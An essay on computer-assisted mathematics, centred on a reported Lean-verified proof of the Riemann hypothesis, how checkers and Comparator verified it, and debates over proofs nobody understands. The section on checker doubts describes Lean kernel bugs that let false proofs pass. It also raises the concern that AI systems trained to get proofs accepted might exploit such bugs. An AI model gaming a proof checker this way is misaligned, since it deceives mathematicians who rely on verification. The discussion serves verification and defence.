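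In 2009 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko derived a complete plan for mating a bare king with a bishop and knight. The mate takes up to 33 moves, and White can force it only in a corner of the color the bishop controls. An expert suggested goals and explained why they suited particular positions. A program generalized these explanations and used the tablebase to find positions where the resulting play went badly wrong, so that the expert could improve the explanations. The finished plan lists the goals in order of importance, and the player pursues the highest one within reach. One goal is to block the black king's way to the wrong-colored corner.

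Guid and colleagues showed the plan, with diagrams and sample games, to three chess teachers, who all considered it suitable for teaching. This is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in students' play. Players knew how to give this mate long before tablebases existed, so the experiment shows that people can recover a teachable method from a table, but not that they can find one where none was known.

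Nunn did something closer to that for five-piece endings, working mostly by hand. Using Thompson's tables, he wrote *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992), *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994) and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings* (1995). The first deals with a rook and pawn against a rook, and the second includes two bishops against a knight. He looked for mutual zugzwangs and looked up alternative moves in the tables until he could explain why one worked and another failed. He also marked every move that was the only way to keep a win or draw, so readers can see where they need to be exact and where they have a choice.

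Nunn's books contain many methods and correct a lot of older analysis. But he needed more than 300 pages for rook and pawn against rook alone, which he organized largely by the position of the pawn. A strong player can learn a lot from this material but may not be able to remember all of it during a game.

In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues had four top grandmasters study positions that illustrated concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. All four did better on new positions after seeing the program's moves. AlphaZero's evaluations, unlike a tablebase's, can be wrong.

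### Which endings gave way

In these studies, people learned the four-piece endings at least well enough to win or to judge the result, but they had only partial success with five pieces. For two bishops against a knight, they found clear goals for some phases but not for the longest one. The 13 masters did not agree on a method for the queen against two bishops. This pattern fits the idea that the human window narrows as endings grow, since adding a piece can multiply the number of positions by about 64, the number of squares on the board. But these efforts, one specialist's year and three letters, were too small to show what a larger group could learn with today's tables.

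What counts as success also matters. Roycroft and the 13 masters worked from the shortest wins, and a plan that wins more slowly might be much easier to remember. From a position where perfect play wins a piece in 30 moves, a player can waste 19 moves and still win the piece on move 49. Browne succeeded, but he needed nearly all of that allowance.

Proving that an ending has no rule people can use would be much harder than searching for one without success. The proof would have to exclude every description short enough to learn, including those built on concepts that no player has thought of yet. The statistician's two days with the illegal positions show how much can depend on the right concept. Nobody has proved this for any of these endings, just as nobody has proved that the result about 7,825 has no short proof. The second respondent's suspicion may still be right for the queen against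 two bishops.

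## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof released only as 17 million lines of code

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Unlike a tablebase, the proof is a complete argument, and a program can check every step. But Alpöge released it only as code, with no version written for people.

### What the hypothesis says

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

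ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so this sum equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over all primes p. The function therefore contains information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to all complex numbers s = a + bi except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part a = ½.

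Mathematicians care about the zeros because they determine how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to x. For x = 10 billion, the true number is 455,052,511 and the estimate is 3,104 too high. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error, and a zero with real part a adds one that grows roughly like xᵃ. The zeros come in pairs with real parts a and 1 − a, so if any zero had a real part below ½, its partner would have one above ½ and add a larger wave. The errors are therefore smallest if all the zeros have real part ½. The estimate would then be off by less than √x · log x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 on, which is about 92,000 for x = 10 billion. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the count of primes.

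Alpöge's code also proves a generalization of the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These are similar sums with repeating weights, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. They describe primes that leave a given remainder, such as 1 or 3 when divided by 4.

### How Alpöge and Claude worked

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic had published a partial result by Claude on a related problem, and noted that the result did not resolve the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

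Alpöge described the later work in a four-page note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Its timeline begins with an announcement by OpenAI on October 6 and ends with the generalized hypothesis on November 16.

The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians had long known that the counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields is true. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

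Mathematicians show that a polynomial vanishes more than once at a point by differentiating it. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so this method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this line would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

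He says he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Readers have only his word for this division of the work, though they don't need to rely on it for the theorem.

### The joke about 250,000 pages

Alpöge wrote in the note that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable. News reports repeated the figure, but three days after the release he admitted on X that it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, confirms that the larger figure was a joke and adds that Alpöge apologized, said he had expected mathematicians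 to see the humor, and stood by the result.

He also gave a simpler reason for releasing no paper, which was that he had thought he couldn't write a readable one anyway. He therefore didn't limit the length of the Lean version, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages is about 35 times the length of Almgren's proof about soap films. The false figure misled people about the size of the argument but didn't affect the case for believing it, which depended on the code.

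### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to judge such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He listed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
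3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Could the proof depend on a bug in the checker?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

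A person can catch that mistake by reading two lines, but other statements require far more reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is evidence because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

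### Reading the statement

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Since n can be 0, the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without it the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

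The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, but the zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum grows without limit. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which tests the effect of removing each condition, gives Mathlib's value at 1 as about −0.977. This value comes from a formula that divides by zero at 1, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and describe the project in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and that version would have been false. Because the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference, which can also be proved in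 Lean.

A reader also has to know that Mathlib's zeta function is the usual one. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so the reader can rely on these two theorems instead of reading the definition line by line.

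The generalized hypothesis needed more care, because Alpöge's release contained its own statements of it. One says that if an L-function is zero at a point whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, the real part is ½. The word "strictly" matters. Adding up only the odd terms of the zeta function gives

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s),

which is also an L-function. It is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, and this happens at infinitely many points with real part 0. If the statement had included real part 0, it would have been false.

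The statements and the list of axioms come to 24 lines, by Artificial Wasteland's count. People had to survey only those lines and the definitions in Mathlib.

### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, Buzzard tried to compile its 13 million lines on his own machine, which soon ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can execute commands that delete or change other files.

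Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks of the proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to the log, all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. The export is a plain file that spells out the proof for other checkers. It contains no commands to execute, so anything malicious in the original code could not interfere with those checks. At 61.6 gigabytes, the file is about three thousand times smaller than the Pythagorean triples proof.

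Compiling shows that the code proves something, but in a library of this size, a changed definition or an extra axiom could go unnoticed. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone other than the author writes a short challenge file that contains only the statement, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator then checks whether the submitted theorem has exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. In the example in Lean's documentation, these are the three standard axioms that most of Mathlib relies on.

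According to Ecosyste.ms, Comparator assumes that the user controls the challenge file, has not compiled the submitted code beforehand, and has a working sandbox. Here the challenge file imported only Mathlib, and Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. At 21:19 UTC, a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proved all five theorems as stated. Comparator was still running when Sutherland last updated the log, but it had passed the comparison of statements. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that both tools gave the same result.

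Sutherland's log also records how several programs checked the proof itself:

| Checker | Result on November 20 | Finished (UTC) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules | About 18:17 | Not given |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the full export | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
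| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules | About 21:55 | Not given |
| Lean's kernel, on the full export | Still running at 22:05 | – | – |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it did not support one type of definition used in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as a missing feature rather than a rejection of the proof.

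Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the same company as the proof. The verdicts come from the checkers, so people don't have to rely on Claude's opinion of the result, and he published the files, logs and digital fingerprints that others need to repeat the work. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated it, starting from Alpöge's own archive. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports no errors in four checks finished by November 21. He also used Claude Code, so it is useful additional evidence that many other people have compiled and checked the code.

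### Why the checkers were in doubt

The fourth question was a serious one in 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura, who developed Lean, recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan reported it.

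Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that the false proof had also passed nanoda, a second checker written separately to catch this sort of error.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which reported another flaw that let Lean accept a very short false proof of Fermat's theorem. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Alpöge's library compiles with version 4.33.1, so a successful compilation by itself was weaker evidence than it would have seemed a year before.

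A known bug in a proof checker poses little risk if a proof contains only honest mistakes, since they are unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. But developers train AI systems to get proofs accepted, and a system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless asked to. Even so, Mark Adams advised auditing Flyspeck as though its author might have cheated, and that advice applies better to 17 million lines written by a machine than it did to the work of Hales's team.

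The Lean developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and by December a public comparison site listed 36. Having more checkers reduces the risk of a shared bug but doesn't eliminate it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real solution was a checker that was itself proved correct.

### Where the regress stops

Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for his checker lean4lean for years, and Breitner didn't want to wait. In July 2026, while on leave before the birth of his first child, he began with a different approach, a program that would translate everything in a Lean proof into sets and justify each step there as it went. If a Lean proof establishes a statement, the set for the proof must belong to the set for the statement. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so no proof of it could pass. The program handled a large part of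 Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

Breitner's later checker, con-leche, avoids that work because it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had similarly verified a checker for the Pythagorean triples proof, but it checked lists of clauses rather than proofs in Lean's logic. Con-leche's correctness proof therefore rules out both programming mistakes and a contradiction in Lean's logic itself, as long as set theory is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, both accepted the Riemann proof.

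A program still has to check the proof that con-leche is correct, but only once, and that proof then covers every theorem con-leche accepts. People also have to trust the compiler and the hardware, though physical faults are unlikely to explain the result here, since different people ran different checkers on different machines and got the same answer.

The guarantee that Lean's logic is consistent is relative to set theory, which is another point where checking stops. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something stronger. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites work by Benjamin Werner that translates a version of this kind of logic into ordinary set theory with additional axioms. These axioms assert that there are inaccessible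 cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. If the axioms led to a contradiction, the guarantee would fail. Mathematicians trust them partly from experience, because nobody has found a contradiction in many decades of use.

Finally, people have to trust their own reading of the 24 lines. The other assumptions apply to every theorem checked in the same way, so the case for the Riemann hypothesis in particular depends on less human judgment than the case for most long papers.

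### A human draft and a bulk release

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before releasing it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note saying several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models.

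About ninety people and their programming agents then formalized the draft. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be slips that Masullo could repair, but the group also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so assuming it would make the proof circular.

Masullo's paper was an early draft released in a hurry, so it would be unfair to treat it as typical of human work. Still, a specialist could read all 940 pages, and for months nobody announced a fatal problem. Alpöge's code was too long for anyone to read, yet within a day people had much better grounds for accepting it than they had for accepting Masullo's draft. But Masullo's readers could point to the exact place where the argument fails, because he had written down what each step was for.

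In October, OpenAI released more machine results than there were people willing to check them. Buzzard counted 722 papers. Torres, summarizing a report in Quanta Magazine, gives 377 results and adds that most came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Code came with 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. Buzzard had no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but in many cases nobody had run them yet. The Riemann proof was tested within a day because the hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics and had a short statement that experts had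 already checked.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Only one of Alpöge's roughly 175,000 files contained comments. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument needs just 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds tools, including established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. The volunteers tried to delete everything the main theorems did not use, but they removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the reduced version never compiled.

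On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions: a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. An ordinary machine with 12 processor cores can build the new proof in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein's check of the compact edition took five hours, and all six of the kernels he used accepted it. The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the definitions underlying their statements are equivalent.

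Jay estimated that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original corresponds to 250,000. If the original corresponds to 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because condensed code may need more explanation per line.

At ten seconds a line, the original would take sixteen years to read, while the compact edition would take 26 eight-hour days. Nobody could understand such dense code at that speed, and it also relies on Mathlib. But a specialist or a small group could now plausibly survey the whole proof. The original was too long to survey partly because nobody had tried to shorten it.

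People have also begun to write explanations of the proof. Rubinstein produced a guide with Claude and two other AI systems, which reached 265 pages by November 22. It covers only the zeta function. It shows that the hypothesis follows from an inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. The guide proves none of these outright, so a reader can follow the plan but must rely on Lean for the thirteen hypotheses. McBurnett lists a later 45-page outline of the shortened proof, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it assumes without proof, and an interactive map of the argument by Bartosz Naskręcki. The number theorist Jack Thorne also gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, and the audience nearly overfilled the lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann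 hypothesis*.

Within ten days, Axiom extended the method to similar functions for whole families of number systems. The extension still assumes three published theorems that Axiom has not formalized.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet decided about the prize and does not intend to hurry. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and raised no doubt about the proof. But it expects the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute drew up its rules when formal proof was much less developed, but it maintains that their principles still hold and that these concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

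## What is missing when a proof is correct but nobody understands it

William Thurston, a leading topologist, had already drawn the Clay Institute's distinction between a correct proof and one that people understand in a 1994 essay, which Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) quote in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. He thought that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the proof itself. He compared the critics to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they wanted to understand something about primes, not to have a list of them.

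Thurston's account is incomplete, because some early critics suspected an error in the printouts. But mathematicians such as Thomassen still want a better proof, even though Gonthier's formal proof has since removed nearly all doubt about the four-color theorem.

### Rav's oracle

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would immediately answer "true" or "false" to any properly stated mathematical problem (Enayat 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). Logicians have proved that no such machine is possible, but Rav used it to ask whether people would still need proofs if they already had the answers.

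If proofs served only to establish which statements are true, mathematicians could give them up and spend their time thinking of conjectures for a machine to check. Rav thought this would be the end of mathematics. He saw its essence as inventing methods, tools, strategies and concepts for solving problems, which people do while looking for proofs. A list of true statements would not contain these inventions, nor would it link theories to one another or help people organize what they know, as proofs do.

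If Guthrie could have asked PYTHIAGORA about his map in 1852, he would have learned at once that four colors are enough. But mathematicians might never have developed Kempe's exchanges or Heesch's discharging, which both have uses beyond that theorem.

Rav's conclusion is too strong, though. Mathematicians could still look for proofs, and PYTHIAGORA would help them, since they could ask it whether a lemma was true before trying to prove it. Enayat points out that mathematicians already look for new proofs of theorems they know to be true, because a second proof can remove an unnecessary assumption or connect two fields. PYTHIAGORA would take away one reason for looking for proofs, and whether people carried on would depend on how much they valued the others.

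Alpöge's code offers more than PYTHIAGORA would, because it contains the whole argument. Axiom could extend his method to other functions, which it could not have done with only the answer "true". Enayat worries more about a future in which machines supply proofs on demand and there is nobody to ask, "how did you come up with that?"

### Whether a proof has to give insight

Rav's argument is about what makes proofs valuable, while De Toffoli and Duede's, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, is about what a proof is. They think a proof must be intelligible, have ideas that mathematicians can share, and give mathematicians insight.

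A reader can in principle check a proof without taking anyone's word for the theorem, but has to understand the proof to do so. For most of history, people could not prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas behind it, so nobody had to ask whether insight was essential.

De Toffoli and Duede also question whether formal proof is the right ideal. If a prose proof is good because somebody could turn it into a formal one, then formal proof looks like the perfect version of what mathematicians do. That ideal caused little trouble while nearly every formal proof began as one that people understood. They suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

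Most people have to take someone's word for the Riemann hypothesis, as a pupil accepts a theorem from a teacher. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers, and Duede himself has argued, with Davey, that people can gain a priori knowledge this way.

The proposal is awkward as a definition of proof if it requires that a proof has already given someone insight. Alpöge's code would then not have been a proof in November 2026, but could become one later, unchanged, once somebody explained it. If experts only need to be able to gain insight from a proof, the code may have been one all along. Mathematicians have already begun to explain the code, so it is too early to call the result empty.

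### Useless proofs and useful mistakes

Weatherall and Wolfson ask what proofs are good for, rather than what counts as a proof. They call a proof formally correct if somebody could translate it into a formal proof. They say it has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do, which includes helping them understand the things they study. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

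A correct proof doesn't necessarily contribute to mathematics, because a computer could produce correct proofs of trivial sums forever without teaching anyone anything. Other theorems may be hard to prove but concern structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics. Even when a theorem is interesting, Weatherall and Wolfson want the proof to show why it is true. They claim that a proof no mathematician can understand does not contribute to mathematicians' work.

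Work doesn't have to be correct to lead to important mathematics. In 1895 Henri Poincaré founded the field now called algebraic topology with a paper so full of errors that he wrote five supplements to it. He claimed that any closed three-dimensional space with the same homology (roughly, the same holes) as a 3-sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere, must be a 3-sphere. He later found a counterexample, which can be built by gluing together opposite faces of a dodecahedron. This led him to a better question, the Poincaré conjecture. Work on the conjecture and its generalizations led to four Fields Medals, one of which Grigori Perelman declined.

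In 1938, Lev Pontryagin got another problem in topology wrong, and his answer led to a construction that topologists still use. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, but as the final volume of his work went to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system contained a contradiction. Logicians spent decades fixing the problem, and their work helped create modern set theory.

Weatherall and Wolfson concede that these were failed attempts at proofs, and that people ultimately need correct arguments to be justified in believing a theorem. Their examples therefore show that people can learn a great deal from an incorrect proof, as graph theorists did from Kempe's, but not that it can fully replace a correct one. All these mistakes were in texts that people could read, so Heawood and Russell could find them.

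The examples are also drawn from the most fruitful errors in history. Most wrong proofs lead nowhere, so the examples are no reason to be less careful about correctness.

### What a certified theorem is good for

Number theorists began to use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise before anyone had explained the proof. János Pintz had proved that, for a large class of functions similar to the zeta function, zeros with real parts above 9/10 are rare. In *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) he extends this to real parts above 3/4, provided that the zeta function grows no faster than a limit that follows from the Riemann hypothesis. For example, the number of zeros with real parts of at least 0.8 up to height T grows roughly no faster than T to the power 0.4, so multiplying T by 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 16. Pintz notes that the result no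 longer depends on any unproved assumption, "accepting the Lean verified proof of RH".

*On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, 2026) provides a second example, which shows more exactly what the certified theorem contributes. It concerns a claim that Pafnuty Chebyshev made in 1853 about two kinds of primes. Primes such as 3, 7 and 11 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, while 5, 13 and 17 leave a remainder of 1. Each odd prime p has the weight e⁻ˣᵖ, where x is a small positive number, so larger primes have smaller weights. For x = 0.1, the primes with remainder 3 have a total weight of about 1.89 and the others about 1.17. Chebyshev claimed that the lead of the first group grows without limit as x approaches 0 and more primes carry significant weight.

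G. H. Hardy, John Littlewood and Edmund Landau showed that this claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the function 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − …, which Alpöge's code covers. So once Lean accepted the code, mathematicians knew without further work that Chebyshev was right, 173 years after he made the claim.

They also know why the first group leads. The formula that connects primes with zeros also counts powers of primes. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, and this shifts the primes themselves toward the other remainder. This shift has a size of about √X, apart from a logarithmic factor, where X = 1/x. The waves from the zeros can offset it. If every zero has real part ½, the waves grow no faster than the shift, and Chebyshev's weights keep them too small to overcome it. A single zero with a larger real part would eventually reverse the lead.

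In 1988 Fujii conjectured that the lead would still grow without limit if xp in the weight were raised to any positive power α, which makes the weights drop more sharply. Neroli proved that this is true for α up to a critical value of about 20.4044 and false above it, where each group of primes repeatedly takes arbitrarily large leads over the other. Neroli also proved Fujii's conjecture that the first group wins if mathematicians apply a certain averaging process to Chebyshev's weights any number of times.

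These proofs use only the location of the zeros from Alpöge's work. Neroli shows that disproving the false conjecture doesn't require even this. If the lead grew without limit for α = 45, an averaging argument would prove Chebyshev's original claim and, with it, the Riemann hypothesis for this function. But that hypothesis implies that the lead keeps changing hands for α = 45, a contradiction. The true conjecture can't avoid the hypothesis this way, because its simplest case is Chebyshev's claim.

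These papers count against the claim that a proof nobody understands contributes nothing to mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that a theorem can be valuable for proving others, and that was all Neroli and Pintz needed. A certified theorem also saves effort, because nobody has to keep searching for a zero off the critical line.

Someone who wants to prove a similar theorem that the code doesn't cover needs to know how the proof works. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what mathematicians had acquired on the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code. They could publicly state their grounds for accepting the theorem. It was a separate task to work out why the argument succeeds, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

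### Tao on digesting proofs

Terence Tao thinks mathematicians should put more effort into that second task. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the work on a problem into five stages: solving it, verifying the solution, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the last stage, a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

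Mathematicians used to be able to reward people for solving problems and mostly get the later stages as well, because someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique that others then studied, taught and applied elsewhere. AI systems can produce solutions much faster than people can absorb them, so the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of progress. Tao calls the likely result "proof indigestion". He recommends giving less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganizing proofs. He adds that AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries organizing.

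Tao also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would have people regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. This is reasonable for a journal with few referees, but applying it to Alpöge's release would have delayed the explanations Tao wants, because other people could only start shortening and explaining the code once they had it. Jack Thorne, who gave a talk on the proof, was not one of its authors.

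Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, is less worried about whether people will understand such proofs. Gamburd reports that Gowers thinks machine proofs have turned out to be badly written but not unreadable, and that the poor writing is "almost certainly a temporary annoyance". He worries more that the social structures that now support the work of digesting proofs might disappear without an adequate replacement. Gamburd suspends judgment about readability because, as far as he knew in September 2026, nobody had yet read the 166-page proof under discussion.

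### Taking apart a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is a better test, because people have had time to study the machine's answer. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map has a polynomial inverse, which takes (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse.

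In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). He had found it with Anthropic's model Fable. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day after the announcement, checks the map in Isabelle.

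A person can survey all of this in an afternoon and still not understand why it works. The formulas have degree 7, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and more than 1,300 of its coefficients had to be zero, but a map of this kind has only 360 coefficients to adjust. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao wrote that in this form the construction looked like a "massive miracle".

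Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao worked out a version that needs little algebraic geometry. The map turns out to be multiplication of polynomials in disguise. For example,

(x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) = (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) = (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6.

Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic factor give the cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3, so you can't tell from the cubic alone which pair someone multiplied. But if the linear factor was x − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, its roots will still be close to 1, 2 and 3, and the one near 1 must belong to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be undone near each pair, but not overall.

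This fails if the linear factor shares a root with the quadratic one, since a small change may split the double root into two roots, with no way to tell which one belongs to the linear factor. Tao excludes these cases with a condition on the coefficients. He then needs a three-dimensional slice of the remaining pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one of them has this property. Tao can verify this by calculation but admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

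Tao's construction produces Alpöge's map, apart from simple changes of variable, and replaces more than a thousand apparent coincidences with one. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of the variables appear in the map but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients too.

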